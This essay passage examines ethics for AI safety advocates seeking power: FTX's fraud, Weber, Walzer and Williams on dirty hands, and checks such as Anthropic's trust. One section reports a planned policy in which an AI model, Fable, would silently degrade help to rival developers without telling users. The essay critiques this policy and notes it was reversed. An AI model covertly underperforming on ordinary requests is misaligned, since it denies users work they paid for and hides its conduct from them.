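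Carlsmith doesn't think that everyone who would accept power is a would-be tyrant, because accepting power that came free of ethical problems is very different from actively trying to become a dictator. Like Thorstad, he considers the claim that AIs will converge on the bad kinds of power-seeking one of the weaker parts of the case for AI risk, though he still finds the risk disturbingly large. But he takes seriously the suspicion that effective altruists meet when they say their goal is to do good. That suspicion comes from history, as do checks and balances and individual rights.

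Humans should differ from the AI they fear in more than preferring better outcomes. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith compared humans with an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. He pointed out that a strict utilitarian with unlimited power would also want to replace human beings, with something that produced pleasure more efficiently. Decent people differ from both because they give some weight to what others want, even when they don't want the same things.

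He illustrated this with a group of kind, law-abiding people who love paperclips and fill their garages with them. A liberal society leaves these people alone, even though their money could easily be better spent. It intervenes against murderers and thieves because they cross the boundaries that let people with different values live together.

Carlsmith's example suggests a way to distinguish between advocates' plans. A law that stops a company from gambling with everyone's lives protects a boundary of this kind, and people who disagree about almost everything else can support it. A plan for one careful group to reach superintelligence first and settle the future according to its own values gives everyone else much less say, even if those values are good. Scott Alexander's Plan C falls between the two, since it is meant to prevent a catastrophe but depends on a few companies to decide when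 and how.

Carlsmith admits that respect for boundaries won't be enough to secure a good future. One admiring reader agreed with the essays' direct arguments but thought that no workable plan for preventing catastrophe followed from them. Someone who expects a reckless company to build superintelligence next year will not be satisfied with advice about respecting boundaries, but they could still use it to decide which plans to refuse to join.

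## Reasoning from ends to means after the collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried gained money and political influence faster than anyone else in effective altruism, and he did it partly by fraud. Since his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, effective altruists have argued about whether his ideas about doing good led him to steal. The answer matters to AI safety advocates because many of them also judge actions mainly by their results and think human survival depends on what they do.

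### What happened at FTX

As a student, Bankman-Fried met the philosopher William MacAskill, who encouraged him to "earn to give", or take a highly paid job and donate much of the income. He became a trader, founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017, and opened FTX in 2019. Neumeister (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* that FTX grew into the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange.

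Bankman-Fried thought donors should take bigger risks than people who spend their money on themselves. A second million dollars adds less to one person's comfort than the first did, but it can buy just as many malaria nets as the first. He took this reasoning very far. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend, testified that he would happily flip a coin if tails destroyed the world, as long as heads made it twice as good.

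In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about repeatedly playing a game with a 51% chance each time of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of losing everything. He was willing to keep playing. After ten rounds the expected value is 22% higher than at the start, but the chance that anything is left is about 0.1%.

FTX told customers that it kept their deposits safe and separate from its own assets, but Bankman-Fried had colleagues alter FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw almost unlimited amounts, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*. He spent the money on investments, real estate and political donations, and on repaying Alameda's lenders. Ellison prepared a balance sheet for lenders that showed Alameda's debts as around $10 billion instead of $15 billion, BNN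 Bloomberg (2023) reported. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not pay. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction, writing that he had used customers' money as "his own personal piggy bank".

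Some of Sam Bankman-Fried's money had gone to AI safety. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund, which planned "bold and decisive tests of new funding models", such as letting chosen individuals give away its money. Within four months it had made 262 grants worth $132 million, including about $32 million for AI safety research by Longterm Wiki's count. The wiki also estimates that about $160 million in promised grants were never paid, though that figure may be the total promised, including grants already paid. The fund's whole staff resigned that November because they did not expect it to honor its commitments and doubted that the money was legitimate.

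Alameda had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* reported that the stake was worth an estimated $1.4 billion by the time of the sentencing. Its sale later helped to repay FTX's customers. Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that his investments had been sound and that everyone would eventually have been repaid. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the court answered that he had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". Kaplan had already compared him to a thief who gambles stolen money in Las Vegas, wins, and expects a shorter sentence for paying it back.

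### Warnings before the collapse

Three people close to the movement had warned in print against reasoning that could excuse this kind of conduct. The earliest warning, Yudkowsky's *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), starts from a guess about evolution. People who sincerely believed that their rulers were corrupt and that they themselves would rule better could win followers. Once in power, they favored themselves and left more descendants. Evolution may therefore have produced people who honestly expect to use power well but fail to do so once they have it.

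If Yudkowsky is right, a sincere feeling that one should take power for everyone's good is weak evidence that one should. He described people whose judgment is biased in this way as running on "corrupted hardware". He proposed a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the group, even when it really would benefit the group. He chose this wording because people would evade a rule that covered only cases where taking power *seems* beneficial by replying that in their case it really is. His evolutionary explanation for the bias is speculative, but his argument depends only on the bias existing.

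In "Integrity for Consequentialists" (2016), Paul Christiano proposed a way to make decisions rather than a list of prohibitions. He compares the consequences of his options as if choosing one made everyone know, even before they dealt with him, that he is the kind of person who would choose it. If he is thinking of breaking a promise, he considers the consequences of the other person having known all along that he would break it. FTX fails this test because nobody would have deposited money with an exchange they knew would lend it to Alameda.

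People often don't find out about misconduct, but Christiano replied that they react more strongly to what they do find if it was well hidden. He expected misconduct with a 5% chance of discovery to damage trust, if discovered, about ten times as much as misconduct with a 50% chance. He did not promise never to lie, and said he probably would if declining to answer would itself reveal a secret. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* raises the difficulty for his approach that people trust someone who abhors lying more than someone who avoids it to protect a reputation. They may be equally wary of someone whose integrity rests on a calculation, since that person could redo it when the stakes rise.

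Ten weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy, Holden Karnofsky warned in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (Karnofsky, 2022) that anyone who maximizes one thing will sacrifice everything else to it, which is a terrible idea unless they are sure they have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists try to maximize good, which they can't define or measure and often disagree about. He thought that even if 80% of the movement's utilitarians concluded that their theory favored honesty, the other 20% could make the movement unusually deceitful, and honesty would then work less well for everyone else.

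Karnofsky believed that effective altruists mostly avoided these dangers because they were reasonable people who did not take the movement's ideas to extremes. After FTX collapsed, he said he would write that part of the essay less reassuringly.

### Why a rule can do better than judgment

Someone who cares only about results may still get better results by keeping a rule than by judging each case. Suppose that breaking some rule, such as the rule against deceiving people who trust you, produces better results in 1 case out of 100. Suppose also that an agent with good judgment recognizes 90% of those cases and wrongly concludes that breaking the rule would help in only 5% of the others.

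In 10,000 cases, breaking the rule does good in 100, and the agent spots 90 of them. Breaking the rule does harm in the other 9,900, but the agent mistakes 495 of those for good cases. Of the 585 cases that look justified to the agent, only 90, or about 15%, are. Breaking the rule in all 585 gives better results than never breaking it only if the average gain is more than 5.5 times the average loss.

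The result depends on how often breaking the rule pays and how often the agent makes mistakes:

| Cases where the action truly pays | Bad cases that look good | Good-looking cases that are good | How large the average gain must be, compared with the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 48% | 1.1 times |
| 1% | 5% | 15% | 5.5 times |
| 1% | 20% | 4% | 22 times |
| 30% | 5% | 89% | 0.13 times |

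If Yudkowsky is right about the bias, people who stand to gain power will mistake more of the bad cases for good ones, as in the third row.

Even a chance of preventing human extinction from AI may not justify a lie, because a mistaken lie could also do enormous harm, for instance by discrediting the people trying to prevent extinction. An advocate could object that the gain looks millions of times larger than the loss, so no realistic error rate would make a rule against lying worth keeping. But the person estimating the gain is also the one whose judgment is in doubt, and people who break rules only when the gain looks huge will tend to pick the cases in which they have overestimated it.

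### Did the ideas cause the fraud?

Naive consequentialism means acting on one's own estimate of the best outcome without allowing for bias, side effects or the value of following rules. Some critics think it explains what happened at FTX. Philanthropy Daily called the coin flip "exactly the type of utilitarian logic" that had led to the criminal charges. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried's views had gradually made her more willing to lie and steal.

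Bankman-Fried's own lawyer told the court that his client made decisions not with malice but "with math in his head", according to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024). The prosecutor, Nicolas Roos, replied that this meant Bankman-Fried would do it again if he thought the mathematics justified it. Judge Kaplan said that this line of thinking was a recurring theme in his judgment of the whole case. Ellison had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to portray herself as influenced by someone else. But her account of Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk matches what he had told Cowen in public.

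Defenders of effective altruism answer that Bankman-Fried misused its ideas, because a competent calculation would have counted the customers' losses and the damage to every cause he supported. On the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, MacAskill pointed to passages in which he, Toby Ord and Karnofsky had warned against reasoning that the ends justify the means.

Bankman-Fried seems to have known arguments like those in the warnings and rejected them. InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like 'don't lie'* reports the fullest version of Ellison's testimony, in which she said he believed that the usual utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing "didn't work". A movement that relies on such arguments to keep its members honest has no protection against a member who finds them unconvincing.

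Others see an ordinary fraud. Judge Kaplan said of Bankman-Fried, "He knew it was wrong", and thought he regretted only making a bad bet that he wouldn't be caught, according to DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud*. Kaplan also rejected the claim that he had acted altruistically. Fortune (2024) reported that Bankman-Fried had spent more than $93 million on political donations and had put his chance of becoming president at 5%. After the collapse, he admitted that the "ethics stuff" was "mostly a front", according to Futurism. That admission is hard to interpret because Kaplan found that he had lied repeatedly under oath.

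Research on white-collar crime supports the view that the fraud at FTX was ordinary financial crime. Eugene Soltes, a Harvard business professor who interviewed dozens of convicted executives for *Why They Do It* (2016), found that most had not carefully weighed costs and benefits before breaking the law. Alameda used FTX customers' money to repay its lenders in June 2022, and executives with no interest in moral philosophy have often hidden losses in similar ways.

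Ambition and the need to cover losses explain most of what Bankman-Fried did, and thousands of other people held similar ideas without stealing anything. Those motives don't explain as well why Ellison went along with him. She said she once would not have believed that she would send lenders false balance sheets. Her testimony suggests that the ideas made the fraud easier to excuse, even if they did not start it.

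### What effective altruists changed

Time magazine reported in March 2023 that people who left Alameda in 2018 had warned several of the movement's leaders, including MacAskill, that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and reckless. They had not warned of theft from customers, since FTX did not yet exist, but the leaders still had reason to look closely at him before accepting his money and lending him their reputation.

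Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed several of the movement's main organizations, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Britain's Charity Commission held its own inquiry and concluded that the British trustees had taken proper steps to protect the charity's money. These findings do not explain why the warnings of 2018 had so little effect, and Effective Ventures did not publish Mintz's full findings.

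Effective Ventures agreed to pay the FTX estate about $27 million, all that it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It also began to split up so that its projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, could become independent organizations with their own boards. This addressed a weakness, since Nick Beckstead, who ran the Future Fund, had also sat on the boards of Effective Ventures, which received Future Fund grants. A small task force wrote advice for other organizations on boards, conflicts of interest and whistleblowing.

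The reforms did less to reduce the movement's dependence on a few rich donors. Losing Bankman-Fried left AI safety groups more reliant on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and the groups expect much of their new money to come from people who own Anthropic shares. People who depend on a donor have a reason not to ask hard questions, even if the donor is honest.

### Thompson's argument about Anthropic

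In his June 2026 essay, Thompson described a milder danger, in which a company breaks no law but stops questioning decisions that happen to benefit it. He thinks Anthropic sincerely believes that it cares about safety more than anyone else. That worries him more than cynicism would, because brilliant people convinced of their good intentions have often used those intentions to justify bad actions.

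Thompson's main examples came from the release of Fable, a version of Anthropic's Mythos model with added safeguards. Anthropic began keeping all user data for 30 days, which it said was necessary to prevent people from bypassing the safeguards. Thompson observed that data about how customers work also helps an AI company improve its products, and he could imagine Anthropic later deciding that safety required training on it.

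Anthropic had also built in limits on Fable's usefulness to anyone developing rival frontier models, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company tells users when it restricts help with hacking or biology, but it planned to apply these limits without telling them. It soon reversed the policy and said Fable would instead pass such requests to another model, Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Thompson saw the original plan as proof that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models. He connected it with the company's disputes with the US government and concluded that its leaders effectively want "power over everything and everyone".

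That conclusion goes further than his evidence. A company can refuse to help its competitors without believing that they have no right to compete, and Anthropic has asked for a government agency that could block Anthropic's own models. It said it introduced the limits because it feared speeding up developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. A company with Anthropic's stated fears would worry about that even if it had nothing to gain. Thompson accepts that the cautious release of Mythos was justified. Anthropic also described the hidden limits in a document it published with the model, whereas FTX lied about what it did with deposits.

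Christiano's test supports Thompson on a narrower point. Anyone could read that the limits existed, but customers could not tell when Fable was deliberately handling their requests badly, and few people would knowingly pay for such treatment.

One decision can't show whether a company acted for safety or for profit, because both motives often lead to the same choice. Amodei's list of commercial sacrifices is better evidence, and it shows that Anthropic has acted against its business interests more often than Thompson acknowledges. However, none of those sacrifices required the company to give up its place at the frontier, and the conclusion that it should is the one its leaders have the most reason to avoid.

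### Too much scruple

People who learn to distrust every argument for taking power can make the opposite mistake. Yudkowsky imagined creatures that overestimate the harm their own gains do to others. They would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen, and would need a rule to look after themselves. Some effective altruists may be closer to this than their critics assume. One reader of Karnofsky's essay thought the movement faced stronger pressure toward moderation than toward extremes, because its members want to be liked and to live normal lives, and fear embarrassing one another.

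The last row of the table shows how much good an overly scrupulous agent can miss. Suppose that taking an influential job does good in 30% of cases, and that the agent judges as well as in the first example. Then 89% of the jobs that look worth taking really are. In 10,000 cases, someone who refuses every such job avoids 350 mistakes but misses 2,700 chances to do good. For example, Britain's AI taskforce might have paid less attention to severe risks if Ian Hogarth had declined to lead it because of his investment in Anthropic.

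A firm rule against deception makes sense because lying to customers, voters or colleagues is seldom right but often looks right to the person who benefits. Accepting a post offered openly by someone with the authority to fill it is right much more often, so people can judge each case, preferably with advice from somebody who has no stake in it. Founding a frontier AI company is harder to classify. It need not involve dishonesty, but the founders gain enormously if they estimate its benefits generously, and they can't easily undo the harm if they are wrong.

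Even a good rule will sometimes give the wrong answer. In the first example, someone who never breaks the rule misses 100 chances to do good in every 10,000 cases. Yudkowsky considered replying that no one could be certain of facing such a case, but he thought this evaded the problem, because such cases can happen. Max Weber and Michael Walzer thought that politicians in this position might have to do wrong and then answer for it.

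## Dirty hands and the ethic of responsibility

The German sociologist Max Weber first gave *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) as a lecture to students in Munich during a revolution. He asked what kind of person should be allowed to "put his hand on the wheel of history".

Weber contrasted two ways of judging political acts. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction (some translators write "ultimate ends") does what is right in itself and does not answer for the results. Weber's example was a revolutionary trade unionist who, if shown that his action will make his own class worse off, will blame the world, other people's stupidity, or God. Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility answers for the results they could have foreseen, and must assume that other people will behave no better than people usually do. For the founder of an AI company, that means expecting rivals to race and investors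 to want returns.

Weber did not equate an ethic of conviction with irresponsibility, or an ethic of responsibility with opportunism. He also thought no ethical theory could settle when a good end justifies dangerous means.

Weber was harshest about people of conviction who had preached love against violence and then called for one last violent deed to end all violence. Army officers had likewise told their soldiers before every offensive that this one would bring victory and peace. Weber feared that people who pursue a final good in this way can discredit their own goals for generations. A pivotal act to shut down rival AGI projects, which Andrew Critch criticized, has the same form, as does any plan to race to superintelligence so that nobody has to race again.

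Good intentions are also less useful to a leader than they seem. A leader needs followers and has to keep rewarding them, so what he achieves depends more on their motives than on his own. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, they were opposed by employees who stood to gain from the company's growth.

Weber thought the ethic of conviction and the ethic of responsibility complete each other, and that only someone with both has a calling for politics. He admired the mature person who feels responsible for consequences and at some point still says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." But he never said where that point is, and Dario Amodei's promise to stop if AI can't be built safely doesn't define it either.

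### Walzer on doing wrong in order to do right

The American political theorist Michael Walzer took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. In *Political Action* (1973), he argued that an act can be exactly right when judged by its results and still leave the person who does it guilty of a moral wrong.

In one of Walzer's examples, a decent candidate can win an important election only by promising school construction contracts to a dishonest local party boss. His supporters hope he will make the deal, and they want him in particular to make it because he hates doing so. In the other, a new leader who has always condemned torture orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows the location of bombs hidden in apartment buildings and set to go off within 24 hours.

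Many utilitarians would say that neither man has anything to feel guilty about. They see moral rules as summaries of what usually works, so a person who breaks one for good reason has made no mistake. Walzer replied that people defend themselves with excuses, which admit fault, as well as justifications, which deny it. When Hamlet says "I must be cruel only to be kind", he admits to being cruel even as he claims a kind purpose. Some utilitarians answer that guilt is useful because it stops people from breaking rules lightly. Walzer pointed out that someone who believed guilt was merely useful would soon stop feeling it.

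Walzer also described the practice of giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges, so that none of them knows who killed the prisoner. This is a kindness to a man who thinks the execution is just. But a man who believes the prisoner is innocent, and takes part for some overriding reason, can't have held that belief seriously if the blanks comfort him. Frontier AI companies divide their work among thousands of people, and each can suppose that their own part made no difference. By Walzer's test, that thought should not comfort anyone who believes the work may kill everybody.

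Weber left politicians to answer for their acts to their own consciences. Walzer distrusted this, because a leader who tells everyone how much he suffers is setting his own penalty and may be a hypocrite. He preferred the view in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whose terrorists kill and then accept execution. He compared this to civil disobedience, in which people break a law and accept the punishment. To choose a fitting penalty, people must examine how bad the act was. Once a fixed penalty ends, the person's hands are about as clean as human hands can be. Walzer admitted that hardly anyone is in a position to impose such a penalty on a politician.

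### Williams on reluctance

In *Politics and Moral Character* (1978), the British philosopher Bernard Williams focused on everyday politics, including its misleading statements, broken promises and unpleasant allies. He thought a politician who refused all such things could not seriously pursue even moral ends. But he also thought that only people who are reluctant to do such a thing when it is necessary "have much chance of not doing it when it is not necessary".

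Nobody is simply disposed to be right every time. Judgment depends on habits of feeling and, in a group, on which objections people can raise and expect others to hear. Bias is one argument for having rules, and Williams's argument adds that a rule is little use in a meeting where everyone would be embarrassed to mention it.

Williams thought reluctance was also the correct response, because the victims have a real complaint. If someone breaks a routine promise to save a drowning child, the person they let down has no reason to complain after hearing why. But people whom a politician has lied to or used may fully understand the reasons and still have a right to complain.

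### Is the idea incoherent?

The philosopher Kai Nielsen called dirty hands a conceptual confusion. He argued that an agent who faces two evils should choose the lesser, and may then feel guilty but is not guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* considers several replies. One is that some other kind of necessity occasionally overrides morality, which would remove the contradiction but might still be false. Another is that morality itself contains both rights and a concern for consequences, which conflict in extreme cases.

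Williams's point about complaints suggests a better reply, because it separates what a person should do from what they then owe the people they wronged. We can consistently tell someone to go ahead and warn them that they will owe those people a good deal afterwards. Nielsen could accept this obligation and still deny that the act was wrong, but little would then remain in dispute about how an advocate should behave.

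### Taking a job at a company that may cause a catastrophe

A person guided only by conviction refuses a job at an AI company, while one guided by responsibility might accept it, as Joe Carlsmith did at Anthropic. Anyone who accepts is then responsible for what the company foreseeably does with their work, including things they argued against. Having done only safety research is a poor defense if that research was always going to make a dangerous product easier to sell.

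Whether working at an AI company dirties a safety advocate's hands in Walzer's sense depends on the job. Jennifer Rubenstein, a political theorist, proposed the term "spattered hands" for aid agencies in refugee camps, where armed groups exploit their food and medicine to do harm the agencies don't intend. Many safety researchers are in roughly this position. Someone who makes the models more capable contributes to the danger more directly. Their case resembles one from the philosopher Victor Tadros, who defends joining an unjust war to restrain how it is fought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that one soldier could hardly restrain an army enough to make up for what it would order him to do. A founder or senior researcher may have that much influence at an AI company, but a new hire probably doesn't.

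In *The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem*, published in Communications of the ACM, Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher advise people who depend on large technology companies to gauge their own influence by working out what would happen if they challenged the company, first privately and then in public. Google seemingly forced out Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, after she wrote about the dangers of large language models. Anyone who expects similar treatment has less influence than they may have claimed when they took the job.

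Above all, such an employee should be willing to resign. Williams noticed that the decision to resign can't rest purely on a calculation of consequences, because some of its effect depends on other people believing that it doesn't. Someone who would stay whenever staying looked slightly more useful can't credibly threaten to leave. Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether an employee is staying for the cause or for the career, so the employee owes them disclosure too. Carlsmith told readers that he had shown his post about joining Anthropic to its communications staff before publishing it, so that readers could take this into account.

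Repair is more awkward because AI companies pay very well. Walzer wanted a penalty for necessary wrongs, but a capabilities researcher who considers the work a necessary wrong may get rich from it. Giving the money away would be a start. Leaving can also be a form of repair if the researcher then helps the people the work endangered. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Fortune, 2026). A public warning does more for other people than a quiet departure, though it doesn't undo his work on training models.

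Anyone who justifies an action as necessary should also try to change the circumstances that make it necessary. For employees who stay at an AI company, that means supporting laws that would end the race, even when their employer opposes them.

### Softening public statements to keep access

Suppose an adviser believes there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. She tells a senator's staff that the risk is "low but worth watching", because she thinks they would stop meeting with her if she gave her real estimate.

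Weber thought that Germany's unconditional publication of documents about its guilt for the war had inflamed passions and obscured the facts, and that an impartial inquiry would have done better. He might therefore have let the adviser keep quiet about some things. But she can foresee that the staff will draft a bill suited to a low risk. When she later asks for a stronger one, they will want to know what has changed.

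For Walzer's purposes, it matters whether the adviser is choosing which true things to emphasize, which is ordinary tact, or saying something she doesn't believe, which is deception. Williams explains why deception is worse here than in some other professions. A lawyer conceals things from the other side, but when a politician conceals something, it is always from the electorate, and the adviser would be hiding a danger from the people it threatens.

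The lie may not be necessary either. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organization, urges people to say what they believe "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. He says listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a view and take it less seriously. He also suspects that many people mistake their own discomfort for evidence that candor would go badly. Soares is a well-known author, and a junior adviser might face worse consequences for the same frankness. Still, Evan Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic after his own public warning.

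The adviser owes the staff a correction while they can still act on it. If she waits until after the vote, she may relieve her conscience, but the law will already be based on the wrong figure. Resigning would not help much, because the staff would go on believing what she told them. Before she softens anything, she should ask whether she can imagine correcting it later, and if she can't, she should treat that as a reason against softening it.

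### Backing a politician whose other positions seem harmful

A donor wants a strong AI law and supports a candidate who promises one, although he thinks the candidate's health policy will cause deaths. On Weber's view, the donor is responsible for the candidate's foreseeable votes on health as well as on AI. He can't excuse himself by saying that he gave the money only for AI. If it helped to elect the candidate, it contributed to both sets of votes, and if it made no difference, he deserves no credit for the AI law.

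The donor's choice resembles Walzer's deal with the party boss but is usually less serious. Every voter has to accept a candidate's bad positions along with the good ones, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that ordinary political compromises of this kind are immoral at all. The donor does something worse if he promotes the harmful position itself, for example by paying for ads that praise the candidate's health policy because ads about AI win few votes.

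He owes amends mainly to the people the health policy hurts. He can criticize the candidate on health, fund the campaign against the policy, and withdraw his support at the next election if the harm outweighs the good. A super PAC would find this hard, since much of its influence depends on staying on good terms with the people it helped to elect. He also owes it to other supporters to disclose where he disagrees with the candidate, since they may otherwise take his donation as approval of everything the candidate stands for.

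### Private persons acting for strangers

Walzer's politician acts "on our behalf, even in our name". By running for office, he has committed himself to trying to win, which is partly why his supporters can reasonably hope that he makes the deal. Ian Hogarth and Paul Christiano fit this account fairly well, because elected governments gave them their posts. Company founders, employees and donors don't fit it, because nobody asked them to decide how much risk everyone else should bear, and most of the people who bear that risk have never heard of them.

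Politicians often say they have no right to keep their hands clean. Walzer thought other people probably do have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. An advocate who seeks such a position therefore can't excuse themselves by saying that duty forced them into it.

Even when people clearly have some authorization, it has limits. Several philosophers argue that citizens authorize their leaders to do necessary wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a client who hires a debt collector has not authorized torture, even if nothing else would recover the money. An AI company can claim much less authority from the public than an elected leader.

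But Camus's assassins held no office either, and Walzer still found the play's view of guilt the most attractive of those he discussed. The assassins gave themselves up to judgment. A private person who does wrong for the public's sake likewise has to accept a judgment they do not control. For a company, that would require formal accountability.

### Whether enormous stakes excuse more

In his later work, Walzer confined dirty hands to a "supreme emergency", in which a whole community faces destruction. He thought that the threat of a Nazi victory justified bombing German cities until roughly the end of 1941, and that the later bombing was simply immoral. Human extinction would easily be bad enough to qualify. But Walzer's judgment also depended on how likely a Nazi victory was. Informed people disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and even more about whether a particular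 lie or alliance would prevent one.

Williams observed that in politics the possible gains can seem so large that even a tiny probability is enough for people's rights to be violated "for the sake of an outside chance". With about 8 billion people alive, an act that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, which would seem to excuse almost any lie. But a lie can also backfire, and if it raises the chance by one in a million, 8,000 more people die on average. Nobody can measure changes that small, so anyone who has already decided that their act helps can use the calculation to excuse anything.

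The philosopher Henry Shue once allowed that torture might be permissible in extreme cases. He later criticized that concession and called ticking-bomb arguments a resort to "dreamland", because they distract from how such choices arise in the real world. Arguments for extreme measures against AI risk often depend on similar certainties, such as a decisive moment, a company known to be careful, and no honest alternative. Very large stakes strengthen the excuse for such measures when there is good evidence for all of these, but otherwise they mostly increase the harm that a mistake would do.

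AI safety advocates may never be able to use the outcome to justify what they did. Walzer rejected the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's view that success removes the guilt, because actual outcomes have too many causes. If no catastrophe happens, nobody will be able to show that a particular lie or job prevented it. After a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to compensate, so advocates have to disclose what they are doing, and be ready to resign, while other people can still stop them.

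## Rules of legitimacy and self-restraint for advocates who hold power

An advocate's willingness to disclose and to resign achieves little if nobody else can act on what they reveal. Legitimacy is the quality of power that the people subject to it have good reason to accept, and it can't rest on the holder's character alone. Three questions test for it:

- Did the holders gain their power fairly, or through deception, pressure or a loophole?
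- Do they use it openly and within limits?
- Can other people take it away?

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that political thinkers since Plato had asked who should rule, when they should have asked how to stop bad rulers from doing too much damage. The usual argument for seeking influence over AI is about who should rule, since the aim is to put careful people in charge. Doing so offers no protection if those people turn out to be careless.

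### Rules for individuals and for the movement

Disclosure is the easiest rule to follow. Advocates can publish who pays them, which companies they own shares in, and which of their relatives work there, before a journalist asks. Political donors can name themselves before an election even when the law lets them wait. Disclosure can also give critics an argument, as it did when METR acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees and that it worked from a research center that also hosted some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) used this admission to argue that METR was not independent. But the admission also gave readers a fair way to judge METR's reports.

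Honesty is harder to check from outside, but one sign of it is that a person gives every audience the same message. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the document offering Anthropic's shares to investors played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He thought Anthropic wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. The filing did warn of existential risk, so Anthropic did not hide that risk from investors. But people who have warned legislators about a catastrophe for years should warn investors just as strongly.

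Another rule is to publish the conditions under which one would resign, as Joe Carlsmith partly did when he joined Anthropic. Each condition should name an event that outsiders can recognize, such as the company ending its evaluators' right to publish. "If Anthropic becomes reckless" is too vague, because the employee would have to decide what counts as reckless after years of working there. Publishing the conditions also gives the employee some leverage, since managers know beforehand whom they would lose.

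Declining equity removes a financial reason to want faster growth, but not other reasons. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, yet few people would doubt that he wanted it to succeed. Employees who decline shares also give up money they could have donated. The rule is therefore most useful for people whose job is to judge the company, such as evaluators and trustees, because owning shares would give them a financial stake in their own judgments. Other employees could arrange for someone else to sell their shares on a fixed schedule, so that they could not profit from timing a sale around a decision they influenced.

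Funders and career advisers can spread money and talent across institutions that are free to criticize one another, so that safety groups depend less on a few donors. Anthropic's gift of stock to its own Public Benefit Fund will help with this only if people Anthropic did not choose decide where the money goes. The drawback of spreading resources is that several small groups will duplicate some work that one large group could do once.

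Advocates can favor measures that bind them as well as their rivals. Before supporting a bill, such as one that creates a licensing system, a company's policy staff could ask whether they would still want it if a competitor's friends ran the agency that enforced it.

Most of these rules are weak because the people they restrain also enforce them. Funders could require disclosure as a condition of a grant, publish the names of organizations that refuse, and hold themselves to the same requirement.

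### Who controls the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to restrain the company from inside. The trust has five seats for people with no financial stake in Anthropic. It owns one special share, which earns no money but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors, four of seven according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The directors supervise the chief executive, so the trustees can influence Anthropic's conduct mainly by choosing directors. They have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

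The founders helped choose the first trustees. Trustees now serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or make people doubt the trustees' independence.

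Four of the five seats were filled when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell.
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

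Mowshowitz complained that this looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That is a fair description, but it may not be a fault. Trustees from the AI safety movement would know more about the risks, but they would share the founders' friends and assumptions. Ngo advises choosing people for competence under stress rather than for how early they began to worry, which would favor someone like Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. The trustees do need someone to tell them when a model is dangerous, and it should not always be the chief executive.

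A vacant board seat can weaken a trust's oversight of a company more than a weak trustee does. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) examined the company's charter just before its public offering. One of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, two of whom were Dario and Daniela Amodei. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Until the trustees filled the seat, their directors could not win a disputed vote against the other three.

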